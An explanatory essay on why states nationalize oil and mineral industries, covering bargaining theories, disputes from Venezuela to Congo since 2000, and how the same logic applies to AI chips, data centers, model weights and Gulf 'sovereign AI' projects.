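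In the 1970s, high oil prices and nationalization were partly two results of the same shift in power. Algeria, Libya and Iraq had all seized company property by the summer of 1972, more than a year before the largest price increases, and the exporters then raised the price themselves. By the 1980s, OPEC's members already owned most of their oil and had little left to take, so the rarity of nationalizations after prices fell is only limited evidence that high prices cause them.

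Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 65 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and found that leaders were more likely to nationalize when prices were high and when they faced few political constraints. A parliament can block a takeover, and a leader who has to share the proceeds with other powerful people gains less from one. Mahdavi counted a nationalization when a state founded a national oil company. The founding date is easy to establish, but it is sometimes not the date of the event that mattered. Iraq, for example, had a state company years before it seized the Kirkuk fields.

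Mahdavi's study also considers how other countries' decisions affect a state's choice to nationalize. States nationalized in waves, a pattern the political scientist Stephen Kobrin had called a "domino effect." Mahdavi argues that the first country to act takes the greatest risk of retaliation, and each one that succeeds makes it safer for the next. In the contract condition, every unpunished seizure lowers *e* for other states. American officials feared this kind of spread in 1953 and again in 1972.

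Countries may also copy each other. Bolivia founded a state oil company in December 1936, and an energy commission under Brazil's dictator Getúlio Vargas soon cited it and Argentina's as examples to follow. A wave in the statistics could come from imitation or from reduced fear of punishment. Both played a part in the Libyan case, because other exporters copied Libya's terms after learning that the companies would pay them.

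Iran's nationalization in 1951 does not fit the main pattern, because oil prices were low and Iran's ruler faced more constraints than most non-democratic leaders. Mahdavi suggests that Iranians acted because they thought the oil income was divided unfairly. Between 1930 and 1950, Britain consistently received more from Iranian oil than Iran did, while Saudi Arabia and the United States received nearly equal amounts from Saudi oil. Saudi Arabia did not begin taking over its oil industry until the 1970s.

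A comparison of two countries can't establish that resentment was the cause. Across all the countries in his study, Mahdavi had to use OPEC membership as a stand-in for feelings about fairness, and he describes the evidence as weaker. Governments joined OPEC for several reasons, including wanting more money. In Texas National Security Review's *Book review roundtable nationalizing natural resources*, reviewers of his later book on the subject asked for more attention to international influences on leaders' bargaining positions.

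### Where the bargain did not obsolesce

Oil fits Vernon's theory almost ideally because the wells cannot move and the basic methods of producing from an easy field change slowly. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, looked for the same pattern among 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. He found that bargaining power affected the outcome of negotiations, but manufacturers had no built-in tendency to lose it.

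Host governments could gain power when an industry's technology was mature and its factories were not part of an international network. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across many countries, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the company's power might even grow. A government that seized such a factory would get the building and machines but not later designs, and it might have no source of parts and no foreign buyers.

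Kobrin judged who had won by the share of the subsidiary that the parent company owned. He recognized that this measure can mislead. A company that ended up with 60 percent got only a fifth of the disputed share if it wanted 100 percent and the government wanted it to have 50, but more than three quarters if it wanted 66 and the government wanted it to have 40. In addition, a third of his observations came from Brazil and Mexico, although the main results held when he allowed for that.

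Technology can restore a company's power in oil too. Kobrin notes that deep-water production and methods for extracting the last oil from old fields gave companies back some of the influence they had lost. A company's power depends on whether the host still needs something that the company has not yet handed over.

Eden and colleagues collect cases in which companies protected themselves in other ways. In Chile, the copper company Kennecott built alliances at home and abroad before the government nationalized it in 1971, and it received almost full compensation. Anaconda, which had no such allies in Chile, received nothing. Oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by enlisting the US government, moving their drilling rigs out of the country and canceling new investments. Rigs can be moved, unlike wells, and a government has no hold over money that a company has not yet invested.

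In Mexico's car industry, bargaining power moved from the government to the companies, the opposite of the shift Vernon described. The government was strongest when foreign carmakers were asking to enter, because they wanted access to Mexican customers. The carmakers grew stronger once they had ties to local suppliers and dealers, because many Mexicans then depended on them.

Eden and colleagues propose a *political bargaining model*, in which the obsolescing bargain is a rare special case. Companies and governments bargain repeatedly over taxes, trade rules and many other policies as well as ownership. The outcome depends on each side's goals, which need not conflict, and on its resources and constraints. Rival companies, home governments, labor groups and international organizations can also affect it.

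The broader model describes more cases than Vernon's theory but predicts less. The side with more bargaining power should win, but that power is hard to measure without first seeing who won. Vernon's theory can be tested against evidence, and Kobrin's evidence contradicted it for manufacturing. The broader model is more useful as a list of things to check before applying the oil pattern to another industry.

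### Treaties as a substitute for force

Governments can also limit their own power over foreign companies by signing a *bilateral investment treaty*, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, for example by treating them no worse than local companies. Many such treaties let a company take a dispute to international arbitrators instead of the host country's courts. Paltseva and colleagues end their main comparison in 1980 because arbitration cases began to appear then and could protect a company even where local courts were weak.

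A treaty raises *e* without a foreign army. This helps most when investors have little trust in a government. If the government in the worked example values next year's dollar at 50 cents, the lowest safe tax without enforcement is 1.00, which leaves the company no profit and so no reason to invest. With *e* at 0.8, a tax of 0.33 is enough. The country gets an industry it would not otherwise have, and the company keeps two thirds of the surplus.

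The same treaty can leave a government worse off if companies already trust it to think ahead. Its lowest safe tax falls from 0.40 to 0.10, so a company with the upper hand can offer it far less. The government may get full production sooner, but it has given up the threat that supported its share.

Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal argue that so many developing countries signed these treaties, even though they could lose by them, because they compete for the same investment. A country that signs alone can attract companies away from its neighbors, which then have a reason to sign as well. A few early signatures can lead all of them to sign, after which none has an advantage and all have lost some freedom to renegotiate. In their model, every country can end up worse off than if none had signed.

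## Disputes over oil and minerals since 2000

Venezuela's investment treaties with many countries did not prevent it from taking majority control of foreign-run oil projects on its territory in 2007. The companies that went to arbitration struggled to collect what they won. In January 2026 American forces captured the country's president, and Washington took control of Venezuela's oil revenue.

### Venezuela from 2007 to 2025

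In the late 1990s, foreign companies built four projects in Venezuela's Orinoco Belt to turn tar-like crude into oil that ordinary refineries could use. Oil was cheap, so the government attracted them with an initial royalty of 1 percent and an income tax of 34 percent. By 2007 the projects were running and oil cost several times as much. President Hugo Chávez's government had raised the royalty and a related extraction tax to a combined 33.3 percent, and the income tax to 50 percent. In February 2007 he decreed that the state company, PDVSA, must own at least 60 percent of each project, up from an average of about 40 percent.

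In this invented example, a barrel sells for $50 and costs $15 to produce.

| | Original terms | New taxes, old shares | New taxes and new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty and extraction tax | $0.50 | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| Income tax | $11.73 | $9.17 | $9.17 |
| Profit for all owners | $22.77 | $9.17 | $9.17 |
| Foreign companies' part | $13.66 | $5.50 | $3.67 |

Higher taxes cost the foreign companies about $8.16 a barrel, and the change in ownership cost them only another $1.83. The state had already taken most of the rent through taxes when it acquired the shares, as had happened in the Middle East in the early 1970s.

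Chevron, Total, Statoil and BP accepted Venezuela's new terms. Exxon and ConocoPhillips refused, lost their projects and went to arbitration. Venezuela had paid roughly book value for the whole industry in 1976, but the two companies wanted payment for lost future profits.

In 2014 a tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration center awarded Exxon $1.6 billion, using a discount rate of 18 percent. At that rate, a project that earns $40 million a year for 25 years is worth about $219 million, compared with $363 million at 10 percent. Because part of the rate reflected the risk of seizure, a government with a worse reputation could owe less. A review committee annulled most of Exxon's award in 2017. ConocoPhillips won about $2 billion in 2018 and $8.7 billion in 2019.

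To collect the first of these awards, ConocoPhillips obtained court orders against PDVSA's oil and terminals in the Dutch Caribbean. PDVSA soon agreed to pay in installments but stopped paying well before it reached the full sum. Other creditors pursued PDVSA's American refining business, Citgo. In November 2025 a federal judge in Delaware approved Citgo's sale for $5.9 billion, though the buyer also needed a license from the US Treasury. Creditors could use the courts to claim only property that Venezuela held abroad, and the process took many years.

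The United States barred most dealings with the state oil company PDVSA in January 2019. Venezuela's output had already fallen from about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2015 to little more than 1 million, because the company lacked money, maintenance and skilled staff. The oil sanctions made this decline worse.

### After the intervention of January 2026

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. Later that month, her government passed a US-backed reform of the oil law that let private companies run projects and sell the oil, and allowed arbitration outside Venezuelan courts.

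Detailed rules followed in July. They opened the business to private firms, from oil production to retail fuel sales, and did not mention PDVSA, according to World Oil's *Venezuela issues sweeping oil regulations to expand private sector role* (2026). PDVSA had already begun giving up managerial control to Chevron and other private companies in 2022, so the larger change was in refining, marketing and distribution. The state company still exists, and it signed a memorandum with Exxon in November.

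Washington's control over the money is more unusual. Venezuelan crude sells on the open market, the buyers pay into an account that the US Treasury manages, and Venezuelan officials ask permission to spend the proceeds. The Associated Press's *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela* (2026) reports that the sales, which included small amounts of gold and other goods, had brought in $12.26 billion by the end of September. Almost 99 percent of that had gone back to Venezuela, mostly through currency sales to its commercial banks. The United States also vetted all 20 buyers, but the published accounts don't name them.

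Venezuela therefore still receives nearly all of this income, but Washington can withhold it and reject buyers. Sanctions give Washington further control. *Venezuela Sanctions Explained* (Martinez, 2026) points out that they still block PDVSA and that American imports of its oil depend on US licenses.

In August the White House also announced that the Pentagon would take 35 percent of North American Blue Energy Partners, a large private producer in Venezuela. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes had tried and failed to buy this kind of stake in Saudi oil in 1943. According to the International Bar Association's *Venezuela*, the Venezuelan deal gives the United States access to more than 65 billion barrels, about a fifth of the country's reserves. Venezuela produced about 1.2 million barrels a day in September, according to OPEC figures cited in *特朗普出手分裂欧佩克？* (樊, 2026). At that rate, 65 billion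 barrels would last almost 150 years.

Companies have been slower to commit money. At a White House meeting in January, Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, called Venezuela "uninvestable." Chevron, Repsol and Shell have since reached agreements there, according to Progressive International's *ExxonMobil Returns to Venezuela as Israeli Firm Eyes Stake in Venezuelan Oil* (2026), which is hostile to the reforms. In its memorandum, Exxon promises only to look at opportunities. MercoPress' *Venezuela signs a memorandum with ExxonMobil for the oil major's return* (2026) found no investment figures or timetable in the document. Exxon said any investment would require "stable policies, clear regulations, strong investment protections and competitive returns," according to MarineLink's *ExxonMobil Takes First Step Toward Venezuela Oil Return* (2026).

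### Has external enforcement returned?

President Trump had demanded in December 2025 that Venezuela return oil and other assets he said it had stolen from the United States. Although the demand sounded like external enforcement in the old sense, the intervention came almost nineteen years after the takeover and did not restore the old contracts. Exxon, which had owned 41.67 percent of the Cerro Negro project, was invited to negotiate a new agreement.

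The intervention probably does more to protect contracts that companies sign now. If a Venezuelan government seized a field today, the proceeds would go into an American account, so the government would gain little even if no soldiers came. A boycott likewise kept Iran from gaining much when it nationalized its oil in 1951.

This protection lasts only as long as Washington controls the account, but an oil field can take more than a decade to repay its cost. Paltseva and colleagues warn that cutting taxes alone can backfire where institutions are weak, because a government that earns little from a contract has little reason to keep it. If Venezuela offers low taxes while the United States holds its money, those contracts may be the first to come under pressure once US control ends, which would make Exxon's caution reasonable.

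The United States has similar financial power over Iraq, whose oil revenue has passed through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York since the 2003 invasion. In 2026 the United States threatened to cut off the money unless Iraq reduced Iranian influence in its government, according to Ya Libnan's *US pushed Venezuela and Iraq to leave OPEC* (2026). The threat did not concern an oil company's contract. A home state that controls a host's revenue can use that control to pursue its own priorities, which its companies may or may not share.

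### OPEC in 2026

Washington also used its influence against OPEC. Reuters' *US pushed Venezuela, Iraq to consider leaving OPEC, sources say* (2026) reports that American officials encouraged both countries to consider leaving and stopped Venezuela from paying its annual dues. Some officials worried that OPEC's limits would eventually restrict the output they hoped new American investment would bring. The Saudi crown prince persuaded the administration to stop pressing Venezuela, and Iraq's oil ministry talked the country's prime minister out of leaving. The State Department told Reuters that high-level officials had not raised the issue with Venezuela.

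Both countries are still members of OPEC, but the United Arab Emirates left in May 2026 after years of frustration with production limits. Qatar had left in 2019, Ecuador in 2020 and Angola in 2024, and OPEC now has 11 members. US Energy Information Administration figures suggest that the UAE's departure could reduce the group's share of global crude output from 35% to 31% (Times of Oman, *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*, 2026).

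The remaining producers disagree about quotas. OPEC+, the wider alliance that includes Russia, had planned to base its 2027 targets on an outside review of how much each member could produce. Each member benefits from a high estimate of its own capacity, which justifies a larger quota. The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq called that too low, and 樊 reports that Iraq wants a quota of 5.9 million. Members failed to agree on November 29 and postponed the decision until as late as June, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). Current targets will stay in place for the first quarter. The next day, Iraq denied a report that it was considering suspending its membership, according to *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

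High prices in 2026 are poor evidence of OPEC's strength. Brent crude, the international benchmark, has ranged from $72 to $114 a barrel since the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026) describes how the war slowed tankers through the Strait of Hormuz. When Gulf producers cannot ship all they want to sell, their quotas hardly matter. Still, the alliance agreed to raise its targets as recently as August, and Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) judged it surprisingly capable of acting. Its strength will be properly tested when the Gulf can export freely again and members have to hold oil back.

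### Seizure and detention in Niger and Mali

Orano, a French state-controlled nuclear fuel company, owned 63.4 percent of Niger's Somaïr uranium mine, and the government of Niger owned the rest. The mine had operated since 1971. After the army took power in 2023, Niger expelled French troops and revoked Orano's permit for a larger deposit. By the end of 2024 Orano had lost control of Somaïr, and in June 2025 Niger nationalized it. The government complained that Orano had taken 86 percent of the uranium sold over the mine's life, more than its ownership share.

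Orano went to arbitration, and in September 2025 a tribunal ordered Niger not to sell the disputed uranium. Niger offered it for sale anyway. In late November trucks carried about 1,000 metric tons away from the mine, but by January 2026 the cargo had only reached the airport at Niamey. A buyer would have had to get the concentrate safely out of a landlocked country, have it made into reactor fuel, and ignore Orano's claim.

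Mali's military government wanted more from Barrick, the Canadian company that owned 80 percent of the Loulo-Gounkoto gold mines, with the state owning the rest. A 2023 mining code raised royalties and allowed the state and local investors to own up to 35 percent of new projects. When Barrick resisted, Mali blocked the company's gold exports, jailed four of its employees in November 2024 and flew about three metric tons of gold out of the site by helicopter. Barrick suspended production in January 2025, and in June a Malian court put the mines under a temporary administrator.

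Barrick and Mali settled in November 2025. Barrick reportedly agreed to pay about $430 million, accepted the new code and dropped its arbitration claim. Mali released the employees and returned the mines, and the ownership shares did not change. The mines had produced roughly 720,000 ounces in 2024. Gold had passed $4,000 an ounce by the time of the settlement, and at that price a year's output would be worth $2.9 billion. The payment was therefore worth less than two months' output.

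Neither France nor Canada used force on behalf of its company, and whatever the United States did in Venezuela, other home states have not returned to that practice. Mali had an advantage over Niger because gold is easy to sell and a helicopter can carry a very valuable load of it. But the Malian government still wanted Barrick back because it needed a company that could run the mines at full output.

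### Export limits in Indonesia and Congo

Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in January 2020. Foreign companies that wanted the ore had to process it in Indonesia. Miners had to sell to local smelters, which kept the domestic ore price low. Chinese companies built most of the smelters. Indonesia now mines more than half of the world's nickel, and cheap Indonesian metal helped to close mines in Australia. The European Union won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization in 2022, but Indonesia appealed to the organization's appeals body, which has no judges, so the ruling has had no effect.

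Indonesia gained a nickel refining industry, but Chinese firms control about three quarters of its capacity. Many smelters also received long tax holidays. After the plants were built, the government raised the ore royalty from 10 percent to between 14 and 19 percent in April 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it would cut the amount of ore companies could mine that year by about a third.

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines around 70 percent of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries. In February 2025, when the price was about $10 a pound, its lowest in nine years, the government suspended all exports. In October it replaced the ban with quotas that allow 96,600 metric tons a year in 2026 and 2027. Congo had produced about 220,000 tons in 2024, so the price had to rise to about $23 a pound for export revenue to stay the same. By the end of 2025 it had reached about $24.

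Congo's royalty remained at 10 percent, so the state gained little money at first, but it kept more than half of its cobalt for later. Glencore supported quotas, while its Chinese rival CMOC, which had expanded production rapidly, opposed them. High prices may encourage battery makers to use cobalt-free designs, which many carmakers had already adopted.

### China's control of processing

Rare earths are a group of metals used in small amounts in products such as powerful magnets. Deposits exist in many countries, including the United States and Australia. The difficult step is separating the metals, which are chemically so similar that a plant may need hundreds of stages. According to the International Energy Agency, in 2024 China mined about 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the finished magnets.

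In April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks Ford had stopped a plant in Chicago and Suzuki had halted production of one of its cars. China announced much wider controls in October, covering some goods made abroad with tiny amounts of Chinese material. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, China suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, but kept the April license requirement.

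State-controlled groups already dominated China's rare earth industry, so the government did not need to expel foreign owners or break contracts. Its export licenses gave it power over buyers in other countries, including countries with their own deposits. Until 2025 the main American mine, Mountain Pass in California, sent much of its ore to China for processing.

A state can lose its power over a commodity when another deposit opens or, if that power rests on processing, when someone else learns the process and builds a plant. In rare earths, developing rival processing takes longer than opening a new deposit, partly because China banned exports of its separation technology in 2023. Japan began financing an alternative supplier, the Australian company Lynas, after China cut off supplies in 2010, but Lynas did not separate its first heavy rare earths until 2025.

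In July 2025 the Pentagon responded to the licenses by agreeing to invest $400 million in MP Materials, the owner of Mountain Pass, for about 15 percent of the company. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, so that cheap Chinese supply could not bankrupt it as soon as it expanded.

### Which cases fit the theories

Vernon's obsolescing bargain depends on sunk investment, and the studies of oil nationalizations point to high prices.

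| Case | State's share before | State's share after | Price at the time | Company money already sunk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 2007 | About 40% of the Orinoco projects | At least 60%, with higher taxes | High | Yes |
| Niger, 2025 | 36.6% of the mine | All of it, disputed | Well above the 2010s | Yes |
| Mali, 2023–25 | 20% of the mines | 20%, with higher royalties | Record | Yes |
| Indonesia, 2020 | 10% royalty on ore | 14–19% from 2025 | Moderate | Mostly not until after the ban |
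| Congo, 2025 | 10% royalty | 10%, on fewer tons | Nine-year low | Yes |
| China, 2025 | State groups dominate | Unchanged | Moderate | No foreign owners |

Venezuela and Mali fit both explanations. Niger fits them less well, because Orano's investment had been at risk for half a century and uranium prices had peaked before the nationalization. The coup and the departure of French troops explain the timing better.

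Congo acted because the price was low, as OPEC's founders had in 1960. Indonesia reversed the usual order by imposing its ban to make companies invest. It raised royalties and cut quotas after they had built the smelters, as Vernon would have expected. Neither theory accounts for China, where the government had power because foreign customers could not replace a supplier in time.

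## Compute and models tested against the oil pattern

Host governments could take over oil fields because the fields could not be moved, local engineers could learn to run them and, by the 1970s, the governments could sell the oil they seized. AI depends on chip factories, data centers, model weights and skilled staff, which a government might want to take over in the same way. The table compares each with an oil field.

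| | Oil field | Chip factory | Data center | Model weights | Skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in place? | Yes | Yes | Building and power supply yes, chips no | No | No |
| How fast does it lose value? | Over decades | Within years, without new machines | Chips in about five or six years | Within a year or two | Slowly, if they keep working in the field |
| Can it be copied? | No | Only with great difficulty | Yes, with enough chips and power | Yes, almost free | Through years of training |
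| Does it work after seizure without the supplier? | Usually | Not for long | For a few years, with growing problems | Yes, with enough compute | Staff can leave |
| Can the host learn to run it? | Yes | Only with foreign machines and materials | Yes | Yes, but training a better model is much harder | Local people can learn the work |
| Are there substitutes? | Oil from elsewhere | Very few | Data centers elsewhere | Open-weight models | People trained elsewhere |

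### Chip factories and data centers

An advanced chip factory is as hard to move as an oil field. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's AI chips, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a 2025 essay from the American think tank IAPS. CEPA, another think tank, reports that TSMC still warns of tight capacity despite capital spending near the top of a $52 billion to $56 billion range.

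A government that seized one of these factories would not have an advanced factory for long. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and tools and materials from a few other firms. Without these suppliers, the factory could run only until its materials and spare parts ran out, and it could not move on to the next generation of chips. Kobrin found that manufacturing companies likewise kept their bargaining power as long as the technology kept changing and production crossed many borders.

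A data center is partly fixed and partly mobile. The building, the grid connection and the cooling plant stay in place and can last for decades. The chips sit in racks that a truck can carry away, and they lose value quickly. In their 2025 accounts, Amazon spread the cost of some of its servers over five years, Meta over five and a half, and Google's parent company over six. These periods are accounting assumptions, and an older chip can still do useful work, but an oil field can produce for decades.

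The chips are also most of the expense. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 current chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A host country can learn to build and run a data center, but it has to buy the next generation of chips from the same foreign suppliers. The consulting firm Strategy& warns Gulf governments in *Meeting the compute imperative in the Gulf countries* that every hardware refresh renews this dependence.

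### Weights and skilled staff

Weights are much easier to take. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. The copy works without the developer's help on any large enough set of chips. But the developer still has the original, so a government that copies a model can use it but doesn't gain control over anyone else's use of it.

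Weights also lose value faster than chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor could match a model two years later with an eighth of the original compute, even on the same chips.

Most governments have no chance to seize the weights of the leading closed models, because the developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell only access. That access can disappear quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. International users regained access to the more widely used model on July 1.

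Skilled staff can go home, as Anglo-Iranian's British employees did in 1951. Oil-producing countries eventually trained their own engineers, and a country can do the same for data centers. Training a leading model is much harder to learn, because the best methods keep changing and money alone can't buy the leading laboratories' experience. Many expensive attempts to catch up with the leaders have failed, and in *Datacenter Delusions*, a 2025 essay on national compute strategies, Leicht could think of only one recent company, xAI, that had perhaps succeeded.

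The distribution of skilled people may be changing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The decline weakens one American advantage but doesn't by itself give any other country enough people to train a leading model.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights. Once a government has a copy, no foreign company or state can switch it off. In this respect it protects against an embargo better than an oil reserve does, because running the model does not deplete it.

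The best open models are now good enough to matter. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. British and American government institutes tested its hacking abilities, which Woodward and Rogoyski treat as important for national defense. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

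On a harder test, which asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in browser software, the open model Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program. The most capable closed models did so in about 20 cases, but the testers had switched off some of their safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. These tests covered only one kind of work.

Open weights therefore limit what a model developer can demand from a foreign government, because the government can use an open model instead. They limit chip suppliers' power much less, because a model of this size needs a large cluster to serve many users. The supply of new open models is also uncertain. China could stop its companies from publishing their best work, and according to press reports in July, the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their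 own lawful copies and the compute to run them. Neither country could withdraw those copies, but they would fall further behind newer models every month.

### What a seized data center would be worth

In the contract condition from the oil studies, a government that seized an oil field with no foreign enforcement gained the year's revenue minus the agreed tax, or *r* − *T*.

Suppose it seizes a foreign company's data center instead. The chip supplier stops sending parts and updates, the developer withdraws its models and foreign customers leave. In this invented example, the government gets only a quarter of the revenue that the company would have kept after tax:

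δV ≥ 0.25(r − T)

The left side is still what the contract's future is worth to the government. With the same numbers as in the oil example, the condition becomes

4T ≥ 0.25(2 − T)

The lowest safe tax falls from 0.40 to about 0.12. If the government also lost three quarters of the tax revenue it would have collected, the lowest safe tax would be 0.10. Either way, the company can keep about 90 percent of the surplus without protection from its home government, compared with 60 percent for the oil company.

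The result depends on what the host can do after the seizure.

| Situation, with no enforcement | Lowest safe tax | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Oil field that keeps its full value | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Data center that keeps a quarter of its value | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| The same data center, if the host could later earn 0.3 a year alone | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the host has found another source of chips and models, and the data center company is no better protected than the oil company. A second supplier of chips, perhaps China, could therefore strengthen a host's bargaining position more than a larger data center would.

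A crisis could also make seizure worthwhile. If the host already receives a tax of 0.40, the data center's revenue would have to rise to 6.8 for one year, more than three times its normal level. That is unlikely in an ordinary market, but in a war between great powers, compute could become that valuable to a government that might not be able to buy more.

### Who controls the Gulf's data centers

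The example assumes that a foreign company owns the data center. In the Gulf, local companies with close ties to the state already own much of what a government could take.

The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a consortium of the Emirati AI company G42 and American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is to cost $30 billion. Under the 2025 plan, G42 will build it and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

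Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has also presented AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

In December 2026 a G42 subsidiary finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and began preparing them for use, as Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports. At Woodward and Rogoyski's ratio of power to chips, 200 megawatts can power roughly 110,000 to 150,000 current chips.

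Those chips can reach Abu Dhabi only on American terms. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the current export rule, in force since July 10. It allows three groups to receive advanced AI chips in the Emirates without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
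- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose permission expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Commerce Department extends it.

The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 are expected to "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again to keep their status. Saudi Arabia gradually turned Aramco from an American company into a Saudi one, whereas the United States is now using chip licenses to press the two Emirati companies to become American.

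The hold-up problem in oil arose because the company had to invest first. In Abu Dhabi, the host's own company is investing billions in buildings that will earn little unless Washington keeps approving chip shipments. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Emirates has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States in return for access. Washington could not easily retrieve chips already in the Emirates, but it could refuse the next shipment.

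The Emirates' partners also risk losses, because the site is vulnerable to attack. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region had not fully recovered by September. Emirati officials are now considering spreading the later stages of the campus across the country and putting some facilities underground. If an attack destroys a data center's chips, the host may need a foreign government's permission to replace them.

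Saudi Arabia's government-backed AI company, Humain, is further behind. In November 2025 it announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The same day, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 advanced chips to both Humain and G42 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Humain's latest plan with Nvidia, from October 2026, covers about 27,000 chips, with large-scale installation starting in mid-2027. Humain is also working with Elon Musk on a 500-megawatt data center. The July rule did not extend the Emirates' exemption to Saudi Arabia.

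### Selling "sovereign AI"

Chip and cloud companies offer governments a way out of this dependence under the name *sovereign AI*. Nvidia uses the term for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these offers with how Aramco presented itself in Saudi Arabia when it was still an American company.

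Aramco called its business an "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians and political scientists to tell its story. It presented itself as helping the king build a modern state, and its historians' accounts supported his territorial claims. The king gained authority, and the company kept access to the oil. Yew and colleagues find similar language on Nvidia's corporate blog, where the company promises countries AI leadership and describes joint projects as partnerships. Governments can also use this language to show that they are not falling behind.

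The comparison with oil is most useful for worker training. British oil companies ran schools in the Middle East, but mainly to make workers more productive, not to produce experts who could run the industry. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India. Yew and colleagues ask whether such programs teach general skills or mostly the use of one company's tools. Nvidia's software for building sovereign models is partly free, but commercial use requires a license that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, software licenses for a cluster the size of the one in Humain's latest plan would cost about $120 million a year.

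Cloud companies make a similar offer in Europe, where Amazon and Microsoft sell services that keep customers' data inside the European Union. An American provider can still cut off a customer, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025, and American law can require it to hand over data stored abroad. Yew and colleagues draw a parallel with the Iraq Petroleum Company, which was foreign-owned despite its name.

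Yew and colleagues admit that the analogy has limits. Oil companies came to buy a resource under the host's territory, while AI companies come to sell one. Oil also exists only in certain places, but sellers of sovereign AI claim that every country can produce its own AI. Yew and colleagues reply that AI companies may still extract something from the host, such as energy or the data its people generate by using the models.

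Their evidence comes mostly from the companies' own publications, so it is a better guide to how companies sell AI than to what buyers receive. A buyer can also know exactly what it is getting. The Emirates has accepted dependence on American chips in return for a place near the front of the industry, which may be a reasonable exchange for a small country. Saudi Arabia took over Aramco despite the language of partnership, but it had a resource that the companies could not bring in themselves, which a buyer of AI chips lacks.

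### The Netherlands and Nexperia

In 2025, the Dutch government did act against a foreign-owned chip company on its territory. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. At the end of September, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block the company's decisions. He feared that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production and know-how out of Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management.

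The Dutch government had a reason to act quickly on chips, because a company might have moved its assets before a later seizure, leaving little worth taking. Oil ministers did not face this risk, because a company cannot move an oil field.

However, most of Nexperia's chips went to a plant in Dongguan, China, for packaging. The Chinese government banned exports of the finished chips in early October, and within weeks carmakers in several countries were short of parts. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November 2025, after China began letting some shipments through. China had used its control of a processing stage to enforce its company's claims, much as it had used its rare earth refineries earlier that year.

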